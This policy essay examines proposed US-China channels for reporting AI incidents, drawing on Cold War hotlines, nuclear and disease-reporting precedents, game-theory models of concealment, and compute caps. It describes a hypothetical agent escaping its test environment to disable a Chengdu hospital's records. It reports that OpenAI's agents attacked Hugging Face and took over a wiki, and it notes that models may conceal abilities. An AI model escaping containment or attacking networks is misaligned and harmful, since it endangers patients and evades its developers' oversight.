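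In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, to exchange routine notices in a fixed format. A 1988 agreement required each country to use the centers to give at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Because every such launch required a notice, neither side had to judge which ones were serious enough to report. The recipient could also compare the notice with what its own satellites and radars detected. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 and stopped sending the data the treaty required, but said it would continue the launch notices.

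### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China set up a telephone line between their leaders in 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link between their defence ministries in 2008. According to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, China did not answer American calls on the leaders' line after US aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after US and Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

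In the Hainan case, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane on 1 April 2001, and the Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission at a Chinese military airfield, where China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days. The Asia specialist Michael Green recalled in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that President George W. Bush tried twelve times to reach Jiang Zemin, the Chinese president, and failed. Diplomats from both governments eventually settled the matter with a carefully worded American letter of regret.

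In February 2023 the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called his Chinese counterpart soon afterwards on the special line, but nobody answered, The Christian Science Monitor reported. China's defence ministry later explained that it had not answered because the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

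Other neighbours have had similar trouble. The Philippine coast guard gave up on its hotline with China after repeated failures, including one during a water-cannon incident, according to USIP's *How the Japan-China Hotline Can Help Stop Crisis from Turning into Conflict*. Defence Blog's *Japan frustrated as China ignores crisis hotline calls* reports, citing Japanese officials, that Japan and China have used their defence line once, for a courtesy call of about twenty minutes.

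China's military has answered at least one American call during a period of tension. Magnier's *Unanswered phones, missed signals* recounts that in 2020 Beijing feared the United States was preparing to attack the Spratly Islands, which China claims. That October General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming. When the conversation became public a year later, some American politicians accused Milley of treason, so even a successful reassurance can be politically damaging to the person who gives it.

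### Why some lines carried traffic and others did not

The Soviet-American arrangements that worked best left officials few decisions to make at the time. Missile launches required notice, and naval reviews followed a set schedule. By contrast, the US-China lines depend on a senior official choosing to answer during a dispute. Karson and Koh write that the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call. That makes it better suited to scheduled conversations than to emergencies.

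Washington and Beijing also disagree about what crisis lines are for. American officials tend to treat them as a safety device that matters most when relations are bad, while China has often treated contact as something to withdraw when it thinks the other side has misbehaved. The Carnegie Endowment observed that in 2021 China resumed talks on climate and trade but was reluctant to reopen crisis lines. American officials have also heard the Chinese objection that such lines are like seat belts for a speeding driver, because American planes may fly close to China more often if the risk of an accident is lower. This argument was weaker for the Soviet Union, whose own ships and planes followed American forces around the world, putting Soviet crews in danger too.

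Another explanation is China's political system, in which an officer may be unable to say anything until the party leadership has settled its position. The American Foreign Policy Council's claim that this political structure makes the channels meaningless is too strong. Beijing took Milley's call, and in September 2024, after months of delay, a regional Chinese commander spoke by video with the head of US forces in the Pacific, a call the Jamestown Foundation discusses in *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*. Later that month, China gave the United States some advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific.

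The maritime safety talks, which began in 1998, show the value and limits of regular meetings. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. But by November 2026 the two militaries had held two working-group meetings in one year and picked topics for the next, according to Global Times. The US has also caused delays. The memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished in early December, partly because officials in the US administration disagreed about it, The Korea Times reported in *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

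For AI, Karson and Koh recommend a voluntary communication line between civilian agencies, with regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep it working. The US State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, could run the American end, and China's Foreign Ministry and Cyberspace Administration could run the Chinese end. Civilian staff might be able to keep talking through the next dispute over Taiwan, though disputes have sometimes interrupted contact between trade and climate officials. It matters more whether a duty officer may acknowledge a warning and forward it to engineers before any political leader has approved a reply.

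### An agent in a hospital network

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that a channel would probably focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an agent on computer security tasks. The agent escapes its test environment, enters the network of a hospital group in Chengdu through rented servers in Singapore, and disables the accounts that doctors use to open patient records, so surgeons postpone operations. Chinese investigators see a skilled intruder from abroad and suspect a foreign intelligence service.

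Twelve hours later the company finds the hospital's address in its logs and tells the US government. A useful first message would go out before anyone fully understood the failure. Chinese staff could test some of its contents within minutes but would have no way to test the rest.

| Content of the first message | What China could check by itself |
|---|---|
| Times of entry, network addresses and accounts the agent used | All of it, against the hospital's own records |
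| Every other Chinese system the agent is known to have entered | The systems on the list, but not whether the list is complete |
| How to block the agent, and confirmation that the company has stopped it | Whether activity stops in the hospital, but not whether copies run elsewhere |
| The company, the model and the task it had | Very little without the company's records |
| A statement that no government ordered the intrusion | Nothing directly |
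| What the sender does not yet know, a named engineer to call, and the time of the next message | Whether the engineer answers and the next message arrives |

China would have to take the most important statement, that this was an accident, largely on trust. Accurate technical details would not prove it, since an attacker would know them too. The list of other systems is better evidence, because a spy agency would be reluctant to reveal a foothold that the victim had not found, although it might give up a few to protect the rest.

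The following example uses invented numbers to show how much a warning could change the Chinese assessment. Suppose Beijing at first thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. It believes Washington would send a message like this after 90% of accidents, and after 30% of attacks as a cover story. A message then raises the probability of an accident to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, and silence lowers it to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7), or about 13%. Now suppose Washington warns of only 40% of accidents, because the scheme is voluntary and officials are nervous. A message then raises the probability to just 57%, and silence lowers it only to 46%.

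When a government warns its rival reliably, the rival is therefore more likely to believe each message, but also more likely to read silence as a sign of guilt. That is dangerous if the government is silent because it doesn't know about the incident. OpenAI needed nine days in July 2026 to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If Beijing expected a call within a day and nobody in Washington knew there was anything to report, the accident in Chengdu would look more and more like an attack. The victim's government should also be able to use the line to ask "is this yours?" and get a prompt answer, even if it is only "we are checking".

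To keep the channel from filling up with accusations, Karson and Koh would exclude attribution, the question of who was responsible, and would send clearly hostile, state-attributed incidents elsewhere. In the hospital case, though, China most needs an attribution: "the agent came from one of our companies." A workable rule might let a government identify its own side's systems as the source but not accuse the other side's.

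China could reply briefly, acknowledging the message, reporting whether the blocking instructions worked and asking for the missing records. The exchange could stay with technical staff unless the harm spread. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Sharing the records would be harder because they might reveal the software flaw that the agent used. The hospital needs to repair that flaw, and a Chinese intelligence service could use it against others. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that a channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

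### Whether warnings lead to limits

Many supporters of the AI channel hope it will lead to something stronger. The best precedent comes from Europe. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states promised to give at least 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. They could choose whether to invite foreign observers. In 1981 the United States complained that the Soviet Union had announced a huge exercise, Zapad-81, without the details it had promised.

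The Stockholm Document of 1986 closed many of these gaps. It lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, doubled the notice to 42 days and made invitations to observers compulsory for larger exercises. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the other state had to let inspectors in within 36 hours, up to three times a year. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. By the end of 1990, binding treaties with inspections had abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles and capped the tanks, artillery and aircraft of both alliances in Europe.

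The order of events does not prove that one agreement produced the next. For ten years after Helsinki, the Soviet Union resisted inspection on its territory. It gave way in 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev had been in power for about eighteen months and wanted to cut military spending. Helsinki probably sped up the Stockholm talks by giving negotiators a tested list of what to announce and ten years of complaints about how states had evaded it, but the Soviet Union was willing to agree because of Gorbachev. Similarly, a partial ban on nuclear tests followed the 1963 hotline within weeks, but governments had been negotiating on tests since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis gave both sides a reason to conclude both agreements.

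Other measures never developed into stronger commitments. The hotline gained satellite links and a fax machine, but neither government took on a duty to use it. The Incidents at Sea Agreement has lasted more than fifty years without leading to any limit on the two navies. The main additional result of nearly three decades of US-China maritime talks is a set of non-binding rules for encounters, dating from 2014.

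Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, nonetheless want Washington and Beijing to form "a habit of talking". Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, make a more specific proposal for a standing body, modelled on the maritime talks, that would agree on definitions, exchange information, set notification procedures and review incidents. In their reading of the record, such talks last if they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides. Sisson told VOA that she expected no major breakthroughs in November, but that even a modest agreement could lay the groundwork for later cooperation.

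Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is more doubtful. VOA reported him as saying that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. The United States leads in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to pause. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University made a similar point in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), saying that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because they value AI for competition.

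McGuire's assessment fits the situation in 2026 better, but it could date quickly, as a similar view of Moscow would have done in 1984. Neither camp has dwelt on the difference in subject between an AI incident channel, which deals with accidents, and a pause, which would deal with training and deployment. Helsinki could prepare the way for Stockholm because both dealt with troops on exercise. Officials who exchanged well-written warnings about runaway agents for years would learn whom to call and how far to believe them, but not how to count chips or measure a training run. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, wants the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system, which is closer to what a limit would cover. The nearest equivalent of Helsinki would be advance notice of every training run above an agreed size, whether or not anything went wrong.

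## Why governments and companies withhold, delay or shade reports

An agreed form and a duty officer are of little use if the officials who know about an accident would rather say nothing. Reporting an accident to a rival harms a government immediately, while staying silent does so only if the rival finds out. A simple model helps show when a government would choose to report.

### The choice as a sum

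Let R be everything a government loses when its rival learns of the accident, including prestige, trade and the secrecy of its weak points. Let H be what the government gains by reporting it, such as technical help or a lower risk that the victim mistakes the accident for an attack. If the government hides the accident, the rival finds out anyway with probability q, and the government then loses D as well as R.

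Telling costs R − H, and silence costs q(R + D) on average. A government therefore does better by telling when

H + qD > (1 − q)R

which is the same as saying that q must exceed (R − H) ÷ (R + D). With invented values of R = 10, D = 10 and H = 1, telling costs 9 and silence costs 20q, so the government tells only if q exceeds 0.45. If H rises to 4, it tells once q exceeds 0.30.

| Situation | R | D | H | Tells only if q exceeds |
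|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.45 |
| More help for a government that tells | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Heavier penalty for hiding | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.30 |
| No penalty for hiding | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Rival goes easy on a government that tells | 5 if it tells, 10 if caught | 10 | 1 | 0.20 |

The chance of discovery matters most, because it also determines how well the penalty for hiding deters anyone. If a rival had only a 5% chance of finding out, the penalty, D, would have to exceed 170, seventeen times the harm from exposure, before reporting became the better choice. No diplomatic penalty is likely to be that large. Help could make up for such weak detection only if it were worth almost as much as the harm from exposure. Whether rivals report honestly therefore depends largely on what each can find out independently.

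The same calculation explains delay. A government that watches for signs of discovery can stay silent at first, then make a seemingly voluntary report just before its rival finds out. If this works, the government avoids D, and the threshold rises to 0.90.

Governments can also shade a report by telling only part of the truth. A rival may be able to see that a network failed but not why, so q is high for the failure and low for the cause. A government that made this calculation separately for each fact would admit the failure and stay vague about the cause.

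A government or company might also avoid learning the facts. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007) modelled a country's decision to look for cases of a disease as well as its decision to report them. A country that expects trade sanctions has less reason to search for an outbreak. An AI developer has a similar reason not to search its old logs, especially if the legal deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it.

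### Talk between opponents

A government that decides to report an incident still needs the other state to believe it. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the recipient cannot check it. *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, describes two extremes. If sender and recipient want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the messages are no more informative than random noise. The sender would send any message that led the recipient to do what the sender wanted, even if it were false, so the recipient would learn to ignore it.

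The United States and China fall between these extremes, since they compete but neither wants a war by mistake. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed such mixed cases in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They found that the sender divides the possible facts into bands and in effect reports only which band the truth lies in.

Suppose an accident's severity is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. The recipient wants to respond in exact proportion, while the sender wants a response one point milder. The recipient can't trust an exact figure, because the sender would gain by understating it. The sender can credibly report only whether the accident is below or above 7. The recipient responds to "minor" at 3.5, the middle of the lower band, and to "serious" at 8.5. A sender with an accident of exactly 7 wants a response of 6, which is equally far from both, so no sender on either side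 of the cutoff gains by lying. If the sender wants a response two points milder, the cutoff rises to 9, and at 2.5 points the report conveys no information.

The theory is more encouraging when the recipient can check the evidence. The economist Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a sender may withhold evidence but cannot lie. In those models, a sender whose accident was trivial shows the evidence so that the recipient doesn't assume it was an average one. The accidents still hidden are then worse on average, which gives the sender with the next mildest accident a reason to show it too. Eventually only the worst accidents stay hidden, so the recipient takes silence as a sign of one.

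This argument assumes that the recipient knows the sender has something to show, which is usually not true of AI incidents. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious incident in a given month, and the government learns of half of them. After a month without a report, the chance that an incident happened is about 5% if the government always reports what it knows, and 10% if it never reports. A rival could hardly base an accusation on that difference. The case of the hospital in Chengdu was different because China already knew about the damage and was waiting for an explanation.

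Governments could make silence easier to interpret by exchanging regular statements even when they have nothing to report. For example, a government could state that a developer had searched its records up to 30 June and found no escapes. That would be a definite claim, which a leaked log could later prove false.

### False alarms, floods and blame

Some misreports are false alarms. On 28 April 1986, staff at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden found radioactivity on workers arriving for the morning shift. They suspected their own plant and evacuated part of it. According to *Accident and immediate consequences*, a timeline by the anti-nuclear group WISE, they ruled out Forsmark as the source at about 15.30. A Swedish warning at noon about a leak at Forsmark would have been honest but wrong. An official who has raised such an alarm once may wait longer the next time. A government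 could also invent an alarm, for example to press its rival to shut down a useful system.

A government or company can also bury an important report among thousands of others. In December 2002 Iraq gave United Nations weapons inspectors a declaration of about 12,000 pages, much of it copied from earlier ones. American banks over-report out of caution instead. The law punishes them for failing to report a suspicious transaction but hardly ever for reporting a harmless one, so they file millions of reports a year. Raising D without limiting what counts as an incident would push AI developers to over-report too.

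A state that can't deny an event may blame an outsider. In March 2020 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the coronavirus to Wuhan. After an AI accident, a developer could claim that foreign hackers had stolen or altered its model, and nobody could test the claim without the developer's records.

A report can also mislead readers about what a model can do. A government that wanted to hide a new hacking ability could describe its use as an ordinary software fault. A government or company might also exaggerate, because an account of a model that got around its safeguards may impress investors or frighten a rival. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran learning how weak Iraq was than about how the United States would react to his refusal of inspectors.

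### The company's sum and the state's

A developer fears that reporting an incident will bring lawsuits, fines and lost customers, while its government fears that it will give a rival state an advantage. The developer is also more likely to be found out if it withholds a report. An employee can talk to a journalist, as happened with the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, but a rival state may never learn what a ministry has in its files.

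Sometimes the company is more willing to report an incident than its government is. The company may want to warn a foreign victim quickly to limit the damage it has to pay for, while the government wants to keep quiet about the software flaw the agent used so that its own spies can use it. In other cases the government would willingly pass on a warning, but the company never tells it about the incident. The rival gets a warning only if the company reports the incident and the government forwards the report. If companies report 60% of their incidents and the government forwards 60% of those reports, the rival hears of only 36%.

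The two decisions also affect each other. American developers that expected their reports to reach Beijing would have another reason not to file them. Washington could remove the developer's name before passing a report on, but there are so few frontier developers that Chinese officials could often guess which one had filed it.

Subordinates within a state have their own motives for withholding or shading reports. After the explosion at Chernobyl in the early hours of 26 April 1986, the plant's managers told Moscow that the reactor was intact. By that evening, officials sent to the site knew this was false, and the next afternoon they evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat. Moscow still did not tell the Soviet public or neighbouring countries, although it could no longer blame the managers' false report for its silence.

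### Nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union hid the nuclear accident at Mayak for three decades but the one at Chernobyl for less than three days. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plutonium plant in the southern Urals. The fallout came down inside the Soviet Union, and the government admitted the accident only in 1989. American intelligence had heard of it by about 1960 but kept the information secret, so Moscow faced no consequences for hiding it.

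Fallout from Chernobyl, by contrast, reached Scandinavia. After workers at Forsmark set off the monitors, other stations found raised radiation levels all along Sweden's east coast, according to Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout*. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and got none until Sweden threatened to go to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Ukrinform's *Chornobyl*. That evening the main Soviet television news carried a 14-second statement. The difference in q is a good part of the reason the same secretive state behaved differently in 1957 and 1986, although Mikhail Gorbachev was also a more open leader than his predecessors.

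Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986). After the first warning, a state must supply eight kinds of data, including the time, the place, the quantity released and the weather. It only has to supply what it has at the time, and the cause may be "assumed or established", so officials can't excuse a delay by saying the inquiry isn't finished. But the convention applies only to releases that could matter for radiological safety in another state, and it doesn't let anyone inspect the site.

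In September and October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) report that an estimated 250 terabecquerels escaped, and that this was probably the largest accidental release ever from civilian reprocessing, the chemical treatment of spent fuel. The IAEA asked 43 states whether they knew of a cause, and none reported one.

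Atmospheric models pointed to the southern Urals, where Mayak stands. Rosatom, the Russian state company that owns the plant, said there had been no incident at any of its sites. Some Russian explanations placed the source in Romania or in a satellite burning up on re-entry. A satellite would have left more ruthenium at high altitude, but researchers found the reverse, according to Science News' *How a 2017 radioactive plume may be tied to Russia*. Measurements of radioactivity alone could not show whether the source was civilian or military, so Hopp and colleagues compared stable isotopes on an air filter from Vienna. The isotopes matched spent fuel from a Russian-designed civilian reactor, of a type that Mayak routinely reprocesses.

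Russia has never accepted responsibility for the 2017 radioactive cloud, which is hard to explain with a theory that relies so heavily on detection. Everyone could detect the cloud, but scientists needed almost three years to build the case about its source, and no government punished Russia for the denial. With D near zero, the model predicts silence unless discovery is almost certain. The case also suggests defining q more strictly, as the chance that others can prove who was responsible and are willing to act on it. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) notes that the amounts were too small to endanger the public. That gave other governments little reason to press the matter and would have given Russia an argument that the convention did not apply.

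### Disease outbreaks

Health officials have more experience getting information from reluctant governments. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) began in southern China on 16 November 2002. The World Health Organization (WHO) detected signs of an outbreak on 27 November through a system that scans the internet, but China dismissed its request for details. WHO asked again on 10 February 2003, after reports in the Hong Kong press. The next day, 87 days after the outbreak began, China reported 300 cases and 5 deaths. SARS reached 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*.

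Under the rules of the time, states had to report only a few listed diseases, and WHO could not publish what it knew about an outbreak without the country's consent. The International Health Regulations of 2005, in force since June 2007, require states to report any event that may become an international emergency. They also allow WHO to share information from other sources if a government refuses to cooperate and the risk is great enough. In the model, these changes raised q without adding inspectors.

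*Empowered by Information*, an unpublished draft by Ge (2025), tested whether this made governments more forthcoming. Ge reasoned that countries with close ties to the West report anyway because they expect help and few border closures, while isolated countries expect closures and little help, so they report only if WHO would otherwise expose them. She counted WHO's outbreak notices for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019 and measured isolation by how far a country's votes at the United Nations differed from those of the United States.

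After 2005, notices rose more for countries isolated from the United States, as Ge had predicted. The size of the effect is uncertain. For each extra point of distance on the voting scale, her count (the number of notices plus one) rose by about 38% in the fullest analysis but about 8% in the simplest. WHO writes the notices, so some of the rise could reflect its new freedom to publish. However, the result held when Ge removed notices that showed no sign of government cooperation.

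Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, argues that governments conceal outbreaks because other states cannot credibly promise not to overreact. Her *Concealing Disease* examined how quickly governments reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 and found that delays came partly from unwillingness to report, as well as from a lack of laboratories, so better equipment alone would not end them.

Some evidence also suggests that offering help can encourage reporting. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* tracked meningitis reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. Reporting fell after an outbreak in 1987 led to stricter vaccination rules for pilgrims to Mecca. After a 1996 epidemic, a new scheme offered vaccines to countries that reported, and reporting rose among countries that had seldom done so before.

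COVID-19 tested the new regulations in China, whose silence had prompted them. On 30 December 2019 the Wuhan health authority sent hospitals internal notices about an unexplained pneumonia, and the notices leaked within hours. The authority announced 27 cases the next day. WHO found the announcement online and asked China for confirmation on 1 January. China replied on 3 January, although the regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. By then Wuhan police had reprimanded doctors for spreading rumours.

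Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but the genome became public only on 11 January, when a Shanghai team released it without official permission. Officials did not confirm until 20 January that the disease spread between people, three days before they closed off Wuhan.

China acknowledged the outbreak within about a month of the first known illnesses, much sooner than in 2003. Leaks had made the outbreak's existence almost impossible to hide, but outsiders had little means of checking how it spread. The model predicts this pattern when a government decides fact by fact what to disclose, but there are other explanations. Doctors were honestly unsure at first, and local officials had their own reasons to keep bad news from Beijing.

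### Returns under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Since 1987 its parties have been supposed to exchange annual returns on matters such as high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 returns for 2023 and 113 for 2024, or about 60% of the membership. By 11 August 2025, 101 of the 189 parties had filed for that year. These figures are good by past standards, since the total first passed 100 in 2023.

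A missing return is weak evidence of concealment, because many small countries have few relevant laboratories and few officials to fill in the forms, and nobody penalises them for not filing. Filing is not strong evidence of honesty either, since the Soviet Union took part in the exchange from the start while running the largest secret biological weapons programme in history. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

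In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate. They add that few people analyse the returns and that many are closed to the public. With so little checking, q depends almost entirely on defectors and foreign spies. According to CBW Events, the returns are still useful at home, because compiling one makes ministries that rarely talk to each other find out what their own country is doing. A government that had to compile a yearly return on AI incidents might learn of some for the first time.

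### Making it cheaper to tell

Aviation regulators have made it less risky for pilots to report their own mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident and had told only their own company. The US aviation regulator then created a confidential reporting scheme and in 1976 gave it to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the names from reports, and a pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for an unintended violation. This kind of legal protection is called a safe harbour.

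A safe harbour makes exposure less damaging only for those who report, which is why the last row of the model's table has the lowest threshold. A national regulator could similarly waive fines for developers that report an escaped agent within days. But NASA's scheme excludes crimes, deliberate violations and actual accidents, and works best for near misses. The channel between Washington and Beijing is for incidents that have already done harm, and whose victims could still sue. The two governments also have no equivalent of NASA, a body that both would trust with an admission.

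A narrow report form also makes reporting less risky for the sender, because it leaves out secrets. Under the nuclear accident convention, states report mainly on what may cross the border, and they can mark data as confidential. A similar AI form would cover which systems an agent had entered and how to block it, but not how the developer had trained it. However, the recipient would often need the omitted details to judge the cause. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have argued for years over whether simpler forms would bring in more returns or only less informative ones. They last changed the forms in 2011, according to a United Nations transcript of August 2025.

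The recipient can also promise restraint. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* explains that international health rules have long rested on such a bargain, in which states report disease and other states limit the harm they do to trade. Recipients often break it. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, 47 states imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's advice, and Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO’s International Health Regulations*, argues that leaders used the barriers to protect themselves from criticism at home. In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus and their government promptly announced it. Within about a day Britain had suspended flights from the region, and other countries followed. South Africa's government complained that these countries were punishing it for being good at detection.

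An American president could promise not to answer a Chinese AI report with new sanctions or chip controls, but the promise would not bind Congress, and Beijing could never be sure whether the next export rule was retaliation. A narrower promise, such as not publishing a report for thirty days, would be easier to trust because Beijing would know at once if Washington broke it.

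## What a limit or pause on frontier models would have to measure

A promise to limit AI development is much harder to check than a promise not to publish a report, because the two governments would first have to agree on a quantity to measure, one that rises with the danger and that each side can observe on the other's territory.

Nuclear negotiators faced the same difficulty. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped the number of their long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count, but set no limit on warheads. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile, so the threat grew while both stayed within the cap.

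The United Nations (2025) lists training runs, test results, the uses of a finished model and the size of computing resources among the things one party might confirm about another's AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, caution that states could reliably verify a limit on operations or on a test score and still miss the risk they wanted to control.

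| Quantity | What it captures | What it misses | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The scale of a training run, and roughly the power of the resulting model | Better algorithms and data; gains after the main run | The developer, and inspectors with access to chips or records |
| Number of chips | The largest run a state could carry out | What the chips are doing | Makers, owners and inspectors; foreign intelligence in part |
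| Measured capability | The danger itself, most directly | Abilities that nobody tests for or that a model conceals | People with access to the model, once it exists |
| Type of research | New algorithms, which may need few chips | Dangerous work that looks harmless | Colleagues, and anyone they tell |
| Deployment | Harm from public use | Tests and use inside the company | Anyone, if the release is public |

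### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Four numbers are enough to estimate it:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. Utilization is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, since chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds. Each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and utilization is 40%. Then

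10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,590,000 ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

An inspector who knew how many chips ran and for how many days, but not their utilization, could conclude only that the total was at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A treaty would also have to define what counts as an operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise.

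Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. The strictest well-developed proposal would use them to ban training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out this draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

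| Operations | Rule | What happens above the threshold | Time for the example's 10,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft | Training needs approval and monitoring | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft | Training is banned | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The law presumes a systemic risk and adds duties | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ | California, SB 53 | Duties for developers of frontier models | 290 days |

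The highest of these thresholds is ten thousand times the lowest, partly because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues therefore chose a low ceiling, reasoning that one set too high could be catastrophic. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover new runs a quarter of that size.

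The law also has to define a single training run, because a company could otherwise train a model in several stages and declare each one separately. California's law prevents this by adding the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material changes to the original total.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, a model that takes *C* operations today will take *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years. With *g* = 3, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, in two years. A cap of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would rule out that model today but allow it in two years.

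The yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. After two years, matching a model that had taken 10²⁶ operations to train would take 3 × 10²⁵ at the slow end and 3.6 × 10²⁴ at the fast end. Negotiators would have to set a cap without knowing which figure was closer to the truth.

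*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of past algorithmic progress came from designs whose advantage grows with scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly. If so, a low cap might weaken more slowly than a high one. But both analyses cover years when people did nearly all the research.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could keep lowering the cap to compensate for better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the agency would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to hold capability steady. It would also have to monitor smaller and smaller sites. At the speed and utilization in the example, a 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips, while one of 1.1 × 10²⁵ takes about 3,200. The best evidence on algorithmic efficiency would come from developers,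 who would benefit from understating it.

### Gains outside the main training run

A developer first trains a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The developer then often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the developer's software rewards the successes. Most of the computing in this second stage can go into generating attempts, which looks much like ordinary use of a finished model. A cap on pretraining would not cover the second stage.

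In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of its models' pretraining. The newsletter writer thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and inferred that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and from training after pretraining. The inference is plausible, but the two models split text into units differently, which may distort the comparison.

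A company can also use more compute when running a finished model, by letting it reason for longer or running many copies at once, without changing its training compute. About 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), which cites METR's investigation. Much of the danger came from the number of agents and their ability to coordinate, neither of which is measured by a cap on training compute.

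AI systems that do research weaken the link further because they could make *g* larger. They could run thousands of small experiments, each well below any threshold, and find a method that lets the next permitted run produce a far more capable model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. But he attributes the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

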